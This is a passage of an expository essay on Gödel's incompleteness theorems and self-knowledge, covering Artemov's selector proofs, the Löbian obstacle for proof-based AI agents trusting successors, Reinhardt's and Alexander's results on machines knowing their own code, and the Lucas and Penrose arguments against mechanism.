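PA can prove each sentence in the series separately, but a proof of the whole series has to be finite. Artemov's solution, which he traces to David Hilbert, is a "selector proof". It has two parts: a program that takes any n and outputs a PA-proof of the nth sentence, and a PA-proof that the program always succeeds. He argues that mathematicians already reason this way. To show in arithmetic that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a method for computing the coefficients and then prove, for whichever two polynomials they have, that the result is correct.

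For consistency, the program takes a derivation D in PA and does the following.

1. It computes a bound on the logical complexity of the formulas in D.
2. It writes down a formula that defines truth for all formulas up to that bound. Tarski's result rules out a single definition for every formula of arithmetic, but there is one for each level of complexity.
3. It proves that the axioms in D are true by this definition and that the rules preserve truth, so every line of D is true.
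4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, it is not a line of D.

PA can prove that this works for every D. Nobody disputes the mathematics, which Grobner extends to the usual axioms of set theory, but people disagree about whether it amounts to a proof of consistency.

*Forward* (Chow, 2019), one of the first replies to an earlier version, compares the proposal to an old argument of Michael Detlefsen's that Chow had found unconvincing. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Heck, 2019) makes a more specific objection. It concerns the statement that a system T proves, for each n, that n does not encode a T-proof of 0 = 1. Heck shows that a modest part of PA proves this statement about every T that contains Q, even if T is inconsistent. If n doesn't encode a T-proof of 0 = 1, T can establish that by checking. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that n encodes no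 such proof. The statement is therefore true even of PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. Artemov replied that this was not his proposal, and Heck answered that the proof in Artemov's paper, once formalised, is a proof of exactly this statement.

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, characterizes exactly what these proofs achieve, without taking sides on the philosophical question. A system T has a selector proof of the consistency of W exactly when T proves "if Con(T), then Con(W)". When T and W are the same system, this is "if Con(T), then Con(T)", which every system proves. The notion still has some content, since PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA₁. But a selector proof in T shows consistency only relative to T, so it cannot provide a reason to believe that T is consistent in the first place.

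In a later survey, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov grants that a program could produce the required proofs by Heck's trick. He excludes such programs by requiring that the selector come from a genuine mathematical argument, as his own does. He adds that the standard view needs a similar informal judgment, because it has to dismiss Rosser's provable consistency statement as contrived. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the formalism alone settles the matter.

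However, the requirement makes the case for consistency depend entirely on the informal argument, which relies on the axioms of PA. Grobner separates Heck's trick from a better selector, which finds the axioms that a given derivation uses and appeals to a proof that those axioms are consistent. But his theorem covers every extension of PA whose axioms a program can list, including inconsistent ones, so PA with the axiom 0 = 1 also has a selector proof of the better kind. Only someone who already accepts the axioms can tell whether such a proof is about a consistent theory.

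Artemov concludes that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. This seems too strong. A program can check whether a particular derivation proves 0 = 1 by reading its last line, but self-trust requires the general statement that no derivation proves it. Deriving that statement from "for every n, PA proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1" requires assuming that what PA proves about such cases is true, and PA cannot prove that assumption about itself.

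### What would a self-proof be worth?

Even if the second incompleteness theorem were false and PA proved Con(PA), the proof would give a doubter no reason to trust PA. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency. Similarly, we learn little by asking people whether they always tell the truth, since honest people and liars will both say yes.

If a system like PA proved its own consistency, that would show it was inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Willard's theories are consistent and do prove their own consistency, but only by using an axiom that states it. We believe they are consistent because of a separate argument that Willard gave in a stronger system.

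Artemov rejects this objection as a misunderstanding of what Hilbert wanted from a consistency proof. On his account, the mathematical argument is what convinces people, and it would fail if the system were inconsistent. Formalising it in PA shows that it used no principles from outside PA. That can be useful to someone who accepts the axioms and wants to know what follows from them.

The more serious loss is Hilbert's hope of using elementary methods that nobody doubted to prove that powerful mathematical systems are consistent. Such a proof would have been useful because its methods would have been more trustworthy than the system itself. But if PA cannot prove Con(PA), no part of PA can prove it either, and most logicians think that PA includes all the elementary methods Hilbert had in mind. The same limit applies to checking an AI system that reasons from strong axioms. A small, well-understood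 program can check each of the system's proofs line by line, but it cannot use weaker axioms to prove that the strong ones are consistent.

### Trusting a successor

Although self-proofs are worth little, an AI system that lacks them can face a practical difficulty. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes one such case, in which an agent takes an action only after proving that it meets some criterion, such as being safe, and can also build a successor or rewrite itself. The paper calls agents that approve the construction of similar agents "tiling" agents, because the pattern repeats.

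Suppose the agent reasons in a system S and wants to build a more capable successor that also reasons in S and follows the same rule.

1. Building the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove that it is safe.
2. The agent does not know what the successor will do. It only knows that the successor will take an action b if S proves "b is safe".
3. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent needs "if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every b.
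4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for those actions that it already proves to be safe.

The agent would therefore have to work out in advance that every action the successor might take is safe, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a smaller example. A machine M may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system and sends a signal when it has proved A. The signal establishes that A is provable, but M can't conclude from this that A is true. M therefore has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed.

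The obstacle is minor in this example because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. It is more serious if the proof is extremely long, or if the successor acts on its own without anyone seeing its proofs first.

One remedy is to give the successor a weaker system. For example, a program that controls a boiler might have to prove that its actions will never bring the pressure above a limit. If it reasons in PA₅, it can approve a successor that reasons in PA₄, because PA₅ proves that PA₄ is consistent. If the boiler's behaviour is fully computable, consistency is enough to ensure that PA₄ never wrongly proves the pressure will stay within the limit. If the pressure did exceed the limit at some step, a finite calculation would show this, and PA₄ could verify the calculation and would contradict its own proof. The successor can then approve one that uses PA₃, and so on. After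 five replacements the controller reasons in plain PA and cannot approve another successor that also uses PA. Starting with a higher system in the sequence allows more replacements, but still only finitely many.

Weaver notes another remedy, which is to change the rule for acting so that M accepts "A is provable" as permission wherever it accepts A. This solves the assistant's case, but M might prove "for every n, A(n) is provable" without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". No consistent system with enough arithmetic can always infer the second statement from the first, because by Heck's argument it could then prove its own consistency. M might also prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half.

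Weaver therefore adds a predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence when there is a perfect rational justification for it. The extended system proves a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible, and it also proves that its consistency is assertible. It avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general principle that whatever is assertible is true. If the designers allow M to act on assertible sentences, M can rely on the assistant. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are sound, the extended system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. The designers have to assume that the axioms are sound, so the trust comes from them and not from M's own proof.

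Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways around the obstacle, but they say these only partly address the underlying puzzles. When Yudkowsky presented the paper online, he explained that he was interested in proof because the risks add up if each self-modification carries an independent risk of disaster. With a 1% risk each time, a hundred modifications have about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. A proof from true axioms has no such risk at each step. He conceded that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and compared it to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power before trying to build a chess computer.

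A reader objected that this was one of an enormous number of possible models of a self-improving AI, such as a national economy or a chess program that adjusts its own weightings. Yudkowsky answered that it is normal to start on a difficult problem with a precise model that fails in known ways. Both have a point. The obstacle is a theorem about agents that act only on proof, and it has no direct consequences for a company that trains a new model and then tests it. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a research note that surveys this work, describes the obstacle as one of many reasons current alignment research doesn't rely on systems proving themselves trustworthy.

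Agents that act on probabilities do not face the obstacle in this form. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who made it in 2013 but did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches first results of that kind for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome.

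## Can a machine know which machine it is?

A program can contain its own complete text, but a consistent system like Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a reasoning machine is given a program text that is in fact its own. Can it know that this text specifies everything it will ever prove? Gödel considered the human version of this question in his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society.

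### Gödel's disjunction

The lecture is about three collections of mathematical sentences. F contains the sentences a given formal system proves, T contains the true ones, and K contains those the human mind can prove. This mind is an idealised knower that has unlimited time and memory and never makes a mistake, so everything in K is true. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* reconstructs Gödel's argument as three claims.

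1. If F is sound, it does not prove every truth. A sound system is consistent, so Con(F) is true, and by the second incompleteness theorem F does not prove it.
2. If the mind can prove that F is sound, the mind can prove something that F cannot, namely Con(F).
3. Either no formal system proves exactly what the mind can prove, or there are true sentences that the mind can neither prove nor disprove. For suppose a system F* proves exactly what the mind can. Then F* is sound, so some truth is missing from F* and therefore from K. The negation of that truth is false, so it is not in K either.

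The last claim is now known as Gödel's disjunction. Sentences that the mind can neither prove nor disprove are called absolutely undecidable. Both halves of the disjunction could be true. Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He also believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he could prove this.

He thought that either half would count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, its workings don't seem reducible to those of the brain, which looks like a finite machine. If there are absolutely undecidable sentences, mathematics can't be just our own creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what it creates. The last premise is doubtful, since programmers often create short programs without being able to tell whether they will halt.

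Gödel limited the second claim to systems that the mind can prove to be sound, so a system F* that matches the mind exactly might still exist. In that case, he said, the mind would be equivalent to a finite machine that is "unable to completely understand its own functioning". The mind could prove the consistency of one system after another without ever noticing a limit, and it would mistake its lack of self-understanding for inexhaustibility.

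Here the mind could have a complete wiring diagram of the brain, or the full text of F*, but not a proof that F* is sound. Gödel later told the logician Hao Wang that if some theorem-proving computer is equivalent to mathematical intuition, then either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly. *A note on knowing machines* (Aldini, Fano and Graziani, 2015) quotes a 1972 remark in which Gödel adds that people might even discover such a machine empirically, although they could not prove that it was equivalent to their intuition.

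### Benacerraf's version

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion in 1967, while criticising J. R. Lucas's argument that minds are not machines. Suppose there is a program j for which all of the following hold:

- I can prove that j has enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems.
- I can prove that everything j proves is something I can prove.
- j does in fact prove everything I can prove.

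Benacerraf assumes that I can also prove my own consistency, on the grounds that I can prove only truths. I can then prove that j is consistent, since it proves nothing that I can't. But j proves everything I can prove, so j proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. Then I am inconsistent too, which contradicts the assumption. So no program satisfies all three conditions. Benacerraf concludes, in a passage quoted by Aldini and colleagues, that he may be a Turing machine, "but one with such a complex machine table" that he cannot find out what it is.

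The argument requires someone to specify j in a way that reveals its instructions. If I point at a sealed box and call it "the machine that I am", I still can't write down the arithmetical sentence that states its consistency. But the argument doesn't require me to recognise j as myself. If someone gives me a readable copy of my program without telling me whose it is, I still can't prove both that it has enough arithmetic and that I can prove everything it proves.

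Benacerraf noticed that his assumption that whatever he can prove is true was suspect. Given a formula for "I can prove the sentence with number n", the assumption leads to a contradiction by the diagonal construction, even if he is not a machine. A precise answer therefore has to start from a consistent theory of knowledge.

### Epistemic arithmetic

John Myhill, William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed such a theory, called epistemic arithmetic. It adds a symbol K to the language of PA. K(A) means that an idealised knower can eventually come to know A. The theory has five principles:

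- **Logic:** the knower knows every logically valid sentence.
- **Modus ponens:** if it knows A and knows "if A then C", it knows C.
- **Factivity:** if it knows A, then A is true.
- **Self-reflection:** if it knows A, it knows that it knows A.
- **Known principles:** it knows the axioms of PA and the four principles above.

By the last principle, the knower knows its own factivity. For every sentence A, it knows "if I know A, then A".

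These are extreme assumptions. Koellner points out that most logically valid sentences have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. He accepts the assumptions for the sake of argument because they help anyone who wants to prove that the mind outstrips every machine, so the result is stronger if the proof fails even for such a powerful knower. With an added symbol for truth, the theory can prove Gödel's disjunction.

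The previous section derived a contradiction from similar assumptions about a reasoner that is certain of its own consistency. That argument used a formula B that applied to the *numbers* of sentences, so the diagonal construction could produce a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". Epistemic arithmetic avoids the contradiction because K applies directly to sentences, the way "not" does. The language has no formula for "the knower knows the sentence with number n", so the construction cannot produce a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence".

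In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2018), the mathematician Samuel Alexander imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows in this language, and identifies the machine with its list. This definition does not involve consciousness. A machine is factive if it lists no falsehoods, so a machine that lists nothing is factive, while one that lists every sentence is not. A machine that lists exactly the theorems of PA is factive, but it does not know that it is.

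### Reinhardt's contradiction

Reinhardt proved that the knower of epistemic arithmetic cannot know which machine it is. In the proof, every program has a number and lists some set of numbers. N(x) is the sentence "program x never lists the number x". For example, if program 50 lists only 7 and then stops, the knower can easily find out that N(50) is true.

If the knower is a machine, there is a program e that lists exactly those x for which the knower knows N(x). It runs the knower's own program, waits for sentences of the form N(x), and prints the number x each time. A machine that knew its own code could write this program and would know what it does. So suppose that the knower knows this:

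For every x, K(N(x)) if and only if program e lists x.

The contradiction then takes six steps.

1. Put x equal to e. The knower knows "K(N(e)) if and only if program e lists e".
2. "Program e lists e" is the negation of N(e). So the knower knows "K(N(e)) if and only if not-N(e)".
3. By its known factivity, the knower knows "if K(N(e)), then N(e)".
4. If K(N(e)) held, N(e) would be false by line 2 and true by line 3. The knower can see this, so it knows not-K(N(e)).
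5. From lines 2 and 4, the knower concludes N(e). So it knows N(e), which means that K(N(e)) is true.
6. But the knower also knows not-K(N(e)), by line 4, and whatever it knows is true. So K(N(e)) is false.

In effect, knowing e removes the protection that the grammar of K provided against the diagonal construction. "Program e lists x" is an ordinary formula of arithmetic, and the knower knows that this formula matches its own knowledge. Applying the diagonal construction to the formula produces the sentence N(e).

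If the knower is a machine but does not know e, the equivalence in line 2 is still true, although the knower can't use it. The equivalence and factivity together imply that N(e) is true and that the knower does not know N(e). So for a machine knower, N(e) is one of the absolutely undecidable sentences in the second half of Gödel's disjunction.

### Knowing that it is some machine

Reinhardt distinguished three versions of the claim that the knower is a machine:

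- Some program lists exactly what the knower knows.
- The knower knows that some program does this.
- There is a particular program that the knower knows to do this.

The last two are easy to confuse. If you know how a raffle works, you know that some ticket will win without knowing which one. Reinhardt's contradiction refutes only the version with a particular program. He proved that the weakest version is consistent with epistemic arithmetic and conjectured that the middle one is too. Carlson proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). A machine can therefore know that everything it knows is true and that it is a machine, without knowing which machine it is.

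This is hard to prove because what such a machine knows depends partly on what it knows about its own knowledge. Carlson first avoids this circularity by splitting knowledge into stages, so that the machine's knowledge at each stage refers only to its knowledge at earlier stages. He proves that a program can list everything the machine knows in this staged version, and then shows that this remains true when the stages are merged into a single notion of knowledge.

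Carlson's machine can repeat the argument about N(e) without knowing e. It knows that *some* program lists exactly the x for which it knows N(x), so it knows that N(x) is true for some number x for which it will never know N(x). It can't identify such a number, because if it could, it would know N(x) for that number.

Knowing that one is some machine is not difficult by itself. Alexander (2020) shows in *Self-referential theories* that this knowledge depends little on which other principles the machine accepts. If a program can list everything a machine knows, then it is true that the machine is some machine, and a program can still list its knowledge once this truth is added. The hard part of Carlson's theorem is combining this knowledge with known factivity, the machine's knowledge that whatever it knows is true.

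### Knowing exactly which machine it is

Reinhardt's argument fails at line 3 if the knower is factive but does not know that it is. Alexander (2018) constructs such a machine in *A machine that knows its own code*.

1. For each number n, write down a theory with the axioms of PA, the principles of epistemic arithmetic other than factivity, and the claim "I know exactly what program n lists". Each theory also states that the machine knows all of these axioms.
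2. A computer can convert n into a program that lists everything that follows from the theory for n.
3. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is some n for which this program and program n list exactly the same sentences.
4. For that n, take the machine that knows exactly what follows from the theory. Its claim about its own code is true.

The machine is also factive, meaning that everything it knows is true. Its axioms are all true, including the one about its code, and whatever follows from true axioms is true. We can see this from outside, but Reinhardt's argument shows that the machine can't know it. Löb's theorem applies to the machine, so it knows "if I know A, then A" only when it already knows A. In particular, it can't know that it doesn't know 0 = 1.

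Alexander's earlier paper, *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), suggests a way to handle principles that are true of a knower but that the knower does not know. It separates "global" axioms, which the agent fully trusts, from "local" ones, which are true but which the agent may not know. If a mathematician knows exactly what follows from PA, we can use the truth of Con(PA) when we reason about her, but we should not conclude that she knows everything we derive from it. For the machine that knows its own code, factivity is a local axiom.

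The results of Reinhardt, Carlson and Alexander fit together as follows.

| What the machine knows about its code | Does it know that it is factive? | Can a factive machine be like this? |
|---|---|---|
| exactly which program it is | yes | no (Reinhardt) |
| that it is some program, but not which | yes | yes (Carlson) |
| exactly which program it is | no | yes (Alexander) |

This is the choice that Gödel described to Wang. Benacerraf's moral was slightly too strong, because a machine can find out which machine it is if it gives up the claim to know that its own conclusions are true.

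Aldini and colleagues found a special case in which Alexander's machine seems to have both kinds of knowledge. The case replaces "program x never lists x" in Reinhardt's argument with "program x lists x", and e now lists the numbers x for which the machine knows this sentence. When x is e, the machine knows "program e lists e if and only if I know that program e lists e". So for this one sentence, it knows both the relevant code and that its knowledge is reliable. But I don't think this weakens the trade-off. Like the sentences Henkin asked about, this sentence is true exactly when the machine knows it, so by Löb's theorem the machine knows it. And whenever the machine already knows A, it can also know "if I know A, then A".

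### Machines that know about each other

The same trade-off appears among several machines. Alexander proves that a family of factive machines can exist in which each machine knows the exact code of every machine, including itself. But each machine can know the factivity only of those below it in a certain ordering. With three machines, the top one can know that the other two are factive, the middle one can know this only about the bottom one, and the bottom one can't know it about any of them. In another kind of family, each machine also knows its own factivity, but it knows the exact codes only of the machines below it. It knows that the rest, including itself, have some code, but not which code.

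Two machines that each know both their codes cannot both know that the other is factive. Suppose Ann and Bob are such machines, and each knows that the other is factive. Bob knows that Ann is factive, so he knows that she does not know 0 = 1. Ann can run Bob's program and see that he knows this. Since she knows that Bob is factive, she concludes that she does not know 0 = 1. But a consistent machine that knows its own code cannot know this about itself.

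An endless chain, in which each machine trusts the next one down, causes problems for a similar reason. Alexander proves that neither kind of family can contain such a chain if the machines also know some basic facts about computable orderings. Without that requirement, some endless chains are possible, although the proof does not construct one. The boiler controllers in the previous section avoided the problem by using a weaker system for each successor, and they ran out of systems after finitely many steps.

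### An AI that reads its own source code

Reinhardt's theorem does not rule out an AI agent opening the file that contains its own program and correctly concluding, "This is the program I am running."

One reason is Chalmers's distinction between internal and external resources. The internal resources of a system F are whatever F itself provides, while its external resources include what it learns through perception. F can learn of its own consistency from an external source without contradiction.

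For example, a program that lists the theorems of PA will never print Con(PA). If we modify it to accept axioms from a user, and the user types in Con(PA), it will print that sentence. Its instructions are the same before and after the user types, but its conclusions now follow from PA plus one more axiom. Similarly, an agent that learns from its developers that its program is sound when run without input now knows something the program would not have proved without input. But the developers' message does not establish that everything the agent can *now* prove is true, because that includes consequences of the message itself. If we count the message as part of the system, the incompleteness theorems apply to the larger system.

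Chalmers also says that if we are a formal system, we certainly cannot find out which one by introspection. This is plausible for human beings but does not hold for formal systems in general. Alexander's machine knows its exact code without perception, because its axioms specify the code correctly. However, it can't come to know from its internal resources that this code is sound.

Reading the source code does not provide that knowledge either. Koellner gives the example of PA with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Anyone could read its axioms, but when Koellner was writing in 2018, nobody knew whether they were consistent. A typical AI program is much harder to assess. Chalmers notes that it might be a large computation that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no",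 with nothing that looks like axioms and rules. There is always an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program, and reading them would not show that they are valid.

A related theorem of Reinhardt's applies to idealised knowers that have only partial information about their code. Suppose such a knower knows that a certain system captures *at least* everything it can know. Then it can't know that the system is consistent, even if the system captures far more than the knower can know.

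Real agents differ from these knowers mainly in being fallible. The file an agent reads as its own program may be an old version, or its developers may be running a modified copy. The agent's belief that the file is its program can be well supported and true, like a person's belief about their blood type after reading a lab report, without being knowledge in the sense of K, which excludes any possibility of error. An agent that sometimes asserts falsehoods is not factive, so failing to know that it is factive is not a gap in its self-knowledge.

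Reinhardt's argument is only six steps long, so limited time and memory matter less here than for many other results about idealised knowers. Suppose a programmer builds a theorem prover that reasons about its own knowledge using the principles of epistemic arithmetic, including known factivity (the prover knows that whatever it knows is true). The programmer then adds the axiom "I am program e", which the prover also counts as known. This makes the prover inconsistent, whether or not e is its actual code, and an ordinary computer could find the contradiction. The programmer can avoid this by dropping either the axiom about the code or known factivity.

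## Do Gödel's theorems show that minds are not machines?

A machine that knows exactly which program it is cannot also know that everything it knows is true. People may seem better placed, because we can apparently step back from any set of rules and see whether it is trustworthy. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tries to use this apparent difference in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) to prove that mechanism, the view that the mind works like a machine, is false.

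### Lucas's argument

1. A machine has a finite number of basic operations and built-in assumptions. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules, so the sentences that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
2. If this system is consistent and has enough arithmetic, it does not prove its Gödel sentence. The machine therefore cannot produce that sentence as true.
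3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

According to Lucas, a source of randomness would not help the machine. It could choose at random which theorem to prove next, but if it also chose its rules at random, it would start proving falsehoods.

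Alan Turing had already pointed out in 1950 that such a victory is over one machine at a time, and that another machine might answer the question correctly. Lucas replies that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better, so one difference from each machine is enough. He compares this to the whole numbers, where every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others. The mechanist can add the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, or even a rule that keeps producing new Gödel sentences, but the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

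### Putnam's objection

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the main objection when Lucas first described the argument to him. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* a system F is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true. The machine can prove this too, because F proves "if Con(F), then G". To do better than the machine at step 3, a person has to know that F is consistent.

Sometimes we do know this. Mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, so they accept its Gödel sentence. But step 5 requires the same knowledge about every consistent machine. For example, we can add to PA an axiom stating that a certain program never halts. If the program does halt, PA can prove that it does, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If the program never halts, the axiom is true and the system is consistent. Someone who could always tell whether such systems are consistent could therefore solve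 the halting problem.

No machine can do that, so anyone who argues from the assumption that people can has already assumed that minds are not machines. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, credits this point to Koellner. He adds that Benacerraf and the logician Per Lindström had similarly remarked that the assumption is implausible, even for an idealised mind.

People also have limits like the machine's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes C. H. Whiteley's 1962 example, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas is consistent, he can't assert this sentence, so it is true. Anyone else can assert it without contradiction, but this doesn't show that other people have a different kind of mind from his.

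### Are people consistent?

Lucas first answered Putnam by defending human consistency. He grants that people contradict themselves, but he says they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them when they notice. An inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, whereas people are selective about what they assert. A machine that matched a human mind would therefore have to be consistent, and a person could assert that it is. He thinks the second incompleteness theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency within the system, not informal arguments from outside it.

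However, being selective does not show that someone is consistent. McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, describes a program that is selective but inconsistent. It answers "False" to "The earth is flat", "True" to "The earth is not flat", and "P and not-P" to every other sentence P. A contradiction makes every sentence a theorem only in a system whose theorems include all the logical consequences of its axioms, and a program need not draw them all.

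A contradiction could also be so well hidden that nobody has found it. Lucas replies that we would revise our principles if we found one. But being willing to fix contradictions does not show that none remain. He also holds that we must assume we are consistent in order to think at all. According to the encyclopedia, that assumption might be necessary and still be false.

Lucas's appeal to informal arguments is circular. He says that a machine cannot establish its own consistency but that no such limit follows for "a mind which is not a machine". This assumes that the mind is not a machine, which is the question at issue. If the mind is a machine, a person's informal arguments are also part of the machine's output.

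In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a paper he read in 1990, Lucas (2003) concedes that his argument has no force against someone who thinks that minds are machines with a deeply buried inconsistency. He objects that such a person can't rationally argue for anything, because all reasoning would eventually end in contradiction. This follows only if a hidden contradiction makes every argument worthless. Frege's system was inconsistent, but much of the arithmetic that he derived in it is correct.

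### The contest with the mechanist

Lucas also answers Putnam by presenting the argument as a contest. The mechanist proposes a particular machine as a model of Lucas's mind, Lucas looks for something it cannot do, and the mechanist may then propose another machine. In *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), a talk from 1996, Lucas compares the contest to the two public examinations that Oxford students take. He asks the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence.

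- If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent, since a consistent system does not prove its Gödel sentence. It fails the first examination because it is not a plausible model of a mind.
- If the answer is no, the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Lucas then knows that the Gödel sentence is true. The machine cannot prove that sentence, so it fails the second examination.

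A mechanist who doesn't know the answer should go away and find out.

This reasoning is valid and requires no special insight from Lucas, but it relies on the mechanist telling him that the machine does not prove its Gödel sentence. The sentence is true exactly when the machine does not prove it, so anyone who believes this answer can infer that the sentence is true. A machine given the same answer as an extra axiom would immediately prove the sentence too. The contest therefore compares a person who has this information with a machine that doesn't.

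The logician Hao Wang objected that Lucas asks too much of the mechanist, because no general procedure determines whether a system is consistent. Lucas replies that we can still tell in many cases. He concludes that mechanism is false because the mechanist can never produce an adequate model. But mechanism is a claim about what minds are, and it does not imply that anyone can identify the right machine. At most, it follows that nobody can both identify the right machine and establish its consistency. Carlson's theorem shows that a machine can even know that it is some machine without knowing which.

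Lucas and his critics also disagree about whether he could keep finding new Gödel sentences. I. J. Good and Judson Webb argued that if he has a reliable method, a programmer could give it to a machine. Lucas answered that he has no complete method, and that people learn how the argument works and adapt it to new cases.

The difficult cases arise when the mechanist adds infinitely many Gödel sentences at once, then the Gödel sentence of the resulting system, and so on. Mathematicians label these stages with ordinal numbers, which continue past all the whole numbers. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene showed that no program can name all the ordinals. Hofstadter suggested that people might run out of names too, while Lucas says that we can always invent more.

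Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, confirms that no algorithm can carry out this process for all the relevant ordinals, but this does not show that human ingenuity can do any better.

### Penrose's first argument

Roger Penrose revived the debate in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Lucas's argument is about one person at a time, while Penrose's is about the methods that mathematicians share. Penrose states his argument in terms of programs that run forever.

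1. Suppose that a program A contains every method mathematicians have for showing that programs never halt. Given a program q and an input n, A halts only if q never halts on n.
2. Let k be the program that takes an input n and runs A on the pair (n, n).
3. If k halted on its own code, then A would halt on the pair (k, k). By step 1, k would then never halt on its own code, which is a contradiction. So k never halts on its own code.
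4. This means that A never halts on the pair (k, k), so A does not show that k runs forever.
5. Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow this reasoning and conclude that k runs forever. So if mathematicians know that A is sound, they have a method that A lacks.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm". His book received nine commentaries in the journal *Psyche*. The commentators disputed whether this conclusion is a problem for mechanism, but none disputed the conclusion itself, as Penrose (1996) observes in his reply. Mathematicians might still use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they can't know is sound.

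Chalmers argues that there could be a sound algorithm that people cannot recognise as sound. If a sound system F captured our reasoning and someone showed it to us, we could not see that it was consistent, because F does not prove its own consistency. Our failure to see this would not be surprising if F were as complex as a brain.

Penrose had argued that we could check F, because mathematicians would not rely on axioms and rules they found dubious. Chalmers answers that F's rules might be too complicated for anyone to assess. In his 1996 reply, Penrose grants that such an algorithm is logically possible but calls it very far-fetched, because it would have to be right about questions that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle and that played no role in our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. But it could also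 have favoured a general ability that is computational, so the evolutionary argument gives no reason to prefer Penrose's explanation.

McDermott defends the other possibility, that mathematicians use an unsound algorithm. In 1879 A. B. Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians did not learn of its error until 1890. Penrose replies that such errors can be corrected, and that he is concerned with what mathematicians can "unassailably" establish. McDermott doubts that any kind of informal conclusion could be guaranteed to be accurate. If someone gave him a program and showed that it produced all his reasoning, he would expect some of its conclusions to be wrong, given his past mistakes.

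Penrose replies that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse. This seems exaggerated, because a method that sometimes fails can still be very reliable. He also distinguishes actual mathematicians from the ideal of correct proof that they try to meet. He admits that it may not seem unreasonable to suppose that mathematicians are computational even though the ideal is not, but he asks how computational beings could recognise such an ideal well enough to correct their errors. One answer is that they recognise it imperfectly, and that other people's criticism catches many of their remaining errors.

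Feferman shares Penrose's conviction that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he finds that the Gödelian argument does nothing to support it. He also lists several logical errors in Penrose's book. For instance, Penrose says that a consistent system remains consistent when we add its Gödel sentence. A counterexample is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent, but its Gödel sentence implies that PA is consistent, so adding that sentence produces a contradiction. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agrees that they don't affect the main argument.

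Feferman's more important objection is about how we come to trust a system. Penrose thinks we do so by understanding what the system is about and seeing that its axioms are true. But logicians can also show that a system is consistent if another, more trustworthy one is. According to Feferman, most everyday mathematics can be carried out in fairly weak systems, and the part that scientists use seems to need only systems that are consistent if PA is. Mathematicians can therefore justify their confidence in their results without being able to recognise that ever stronger systems are sound.

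### "Suppose that I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which most reviewers missed. Here "I am F" means that the formal system F captures every method of proof that humans could in principle use. In Penrose's 1996 version, a mathematician reasons as follows.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. Given the supposition, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
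4. The Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now proved "if I am F, then G(F′)". Since F captures all human methods of proof, F proves this as well.
6. F′ has the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 4.
7. So I am not F. The same reasoning applies to every other formal system.

This argument avoids Putnam's objection because the mathematician doesn't have to examine F and see that it is sound. If F captures human methods and those methods are sound, then F is sound too. The mathematician also doesn't have to *know* which system captures them. Chalmers presented the argument with the stronger supposition "I know that I am F", and Penrose replied that "I am F" is enough.

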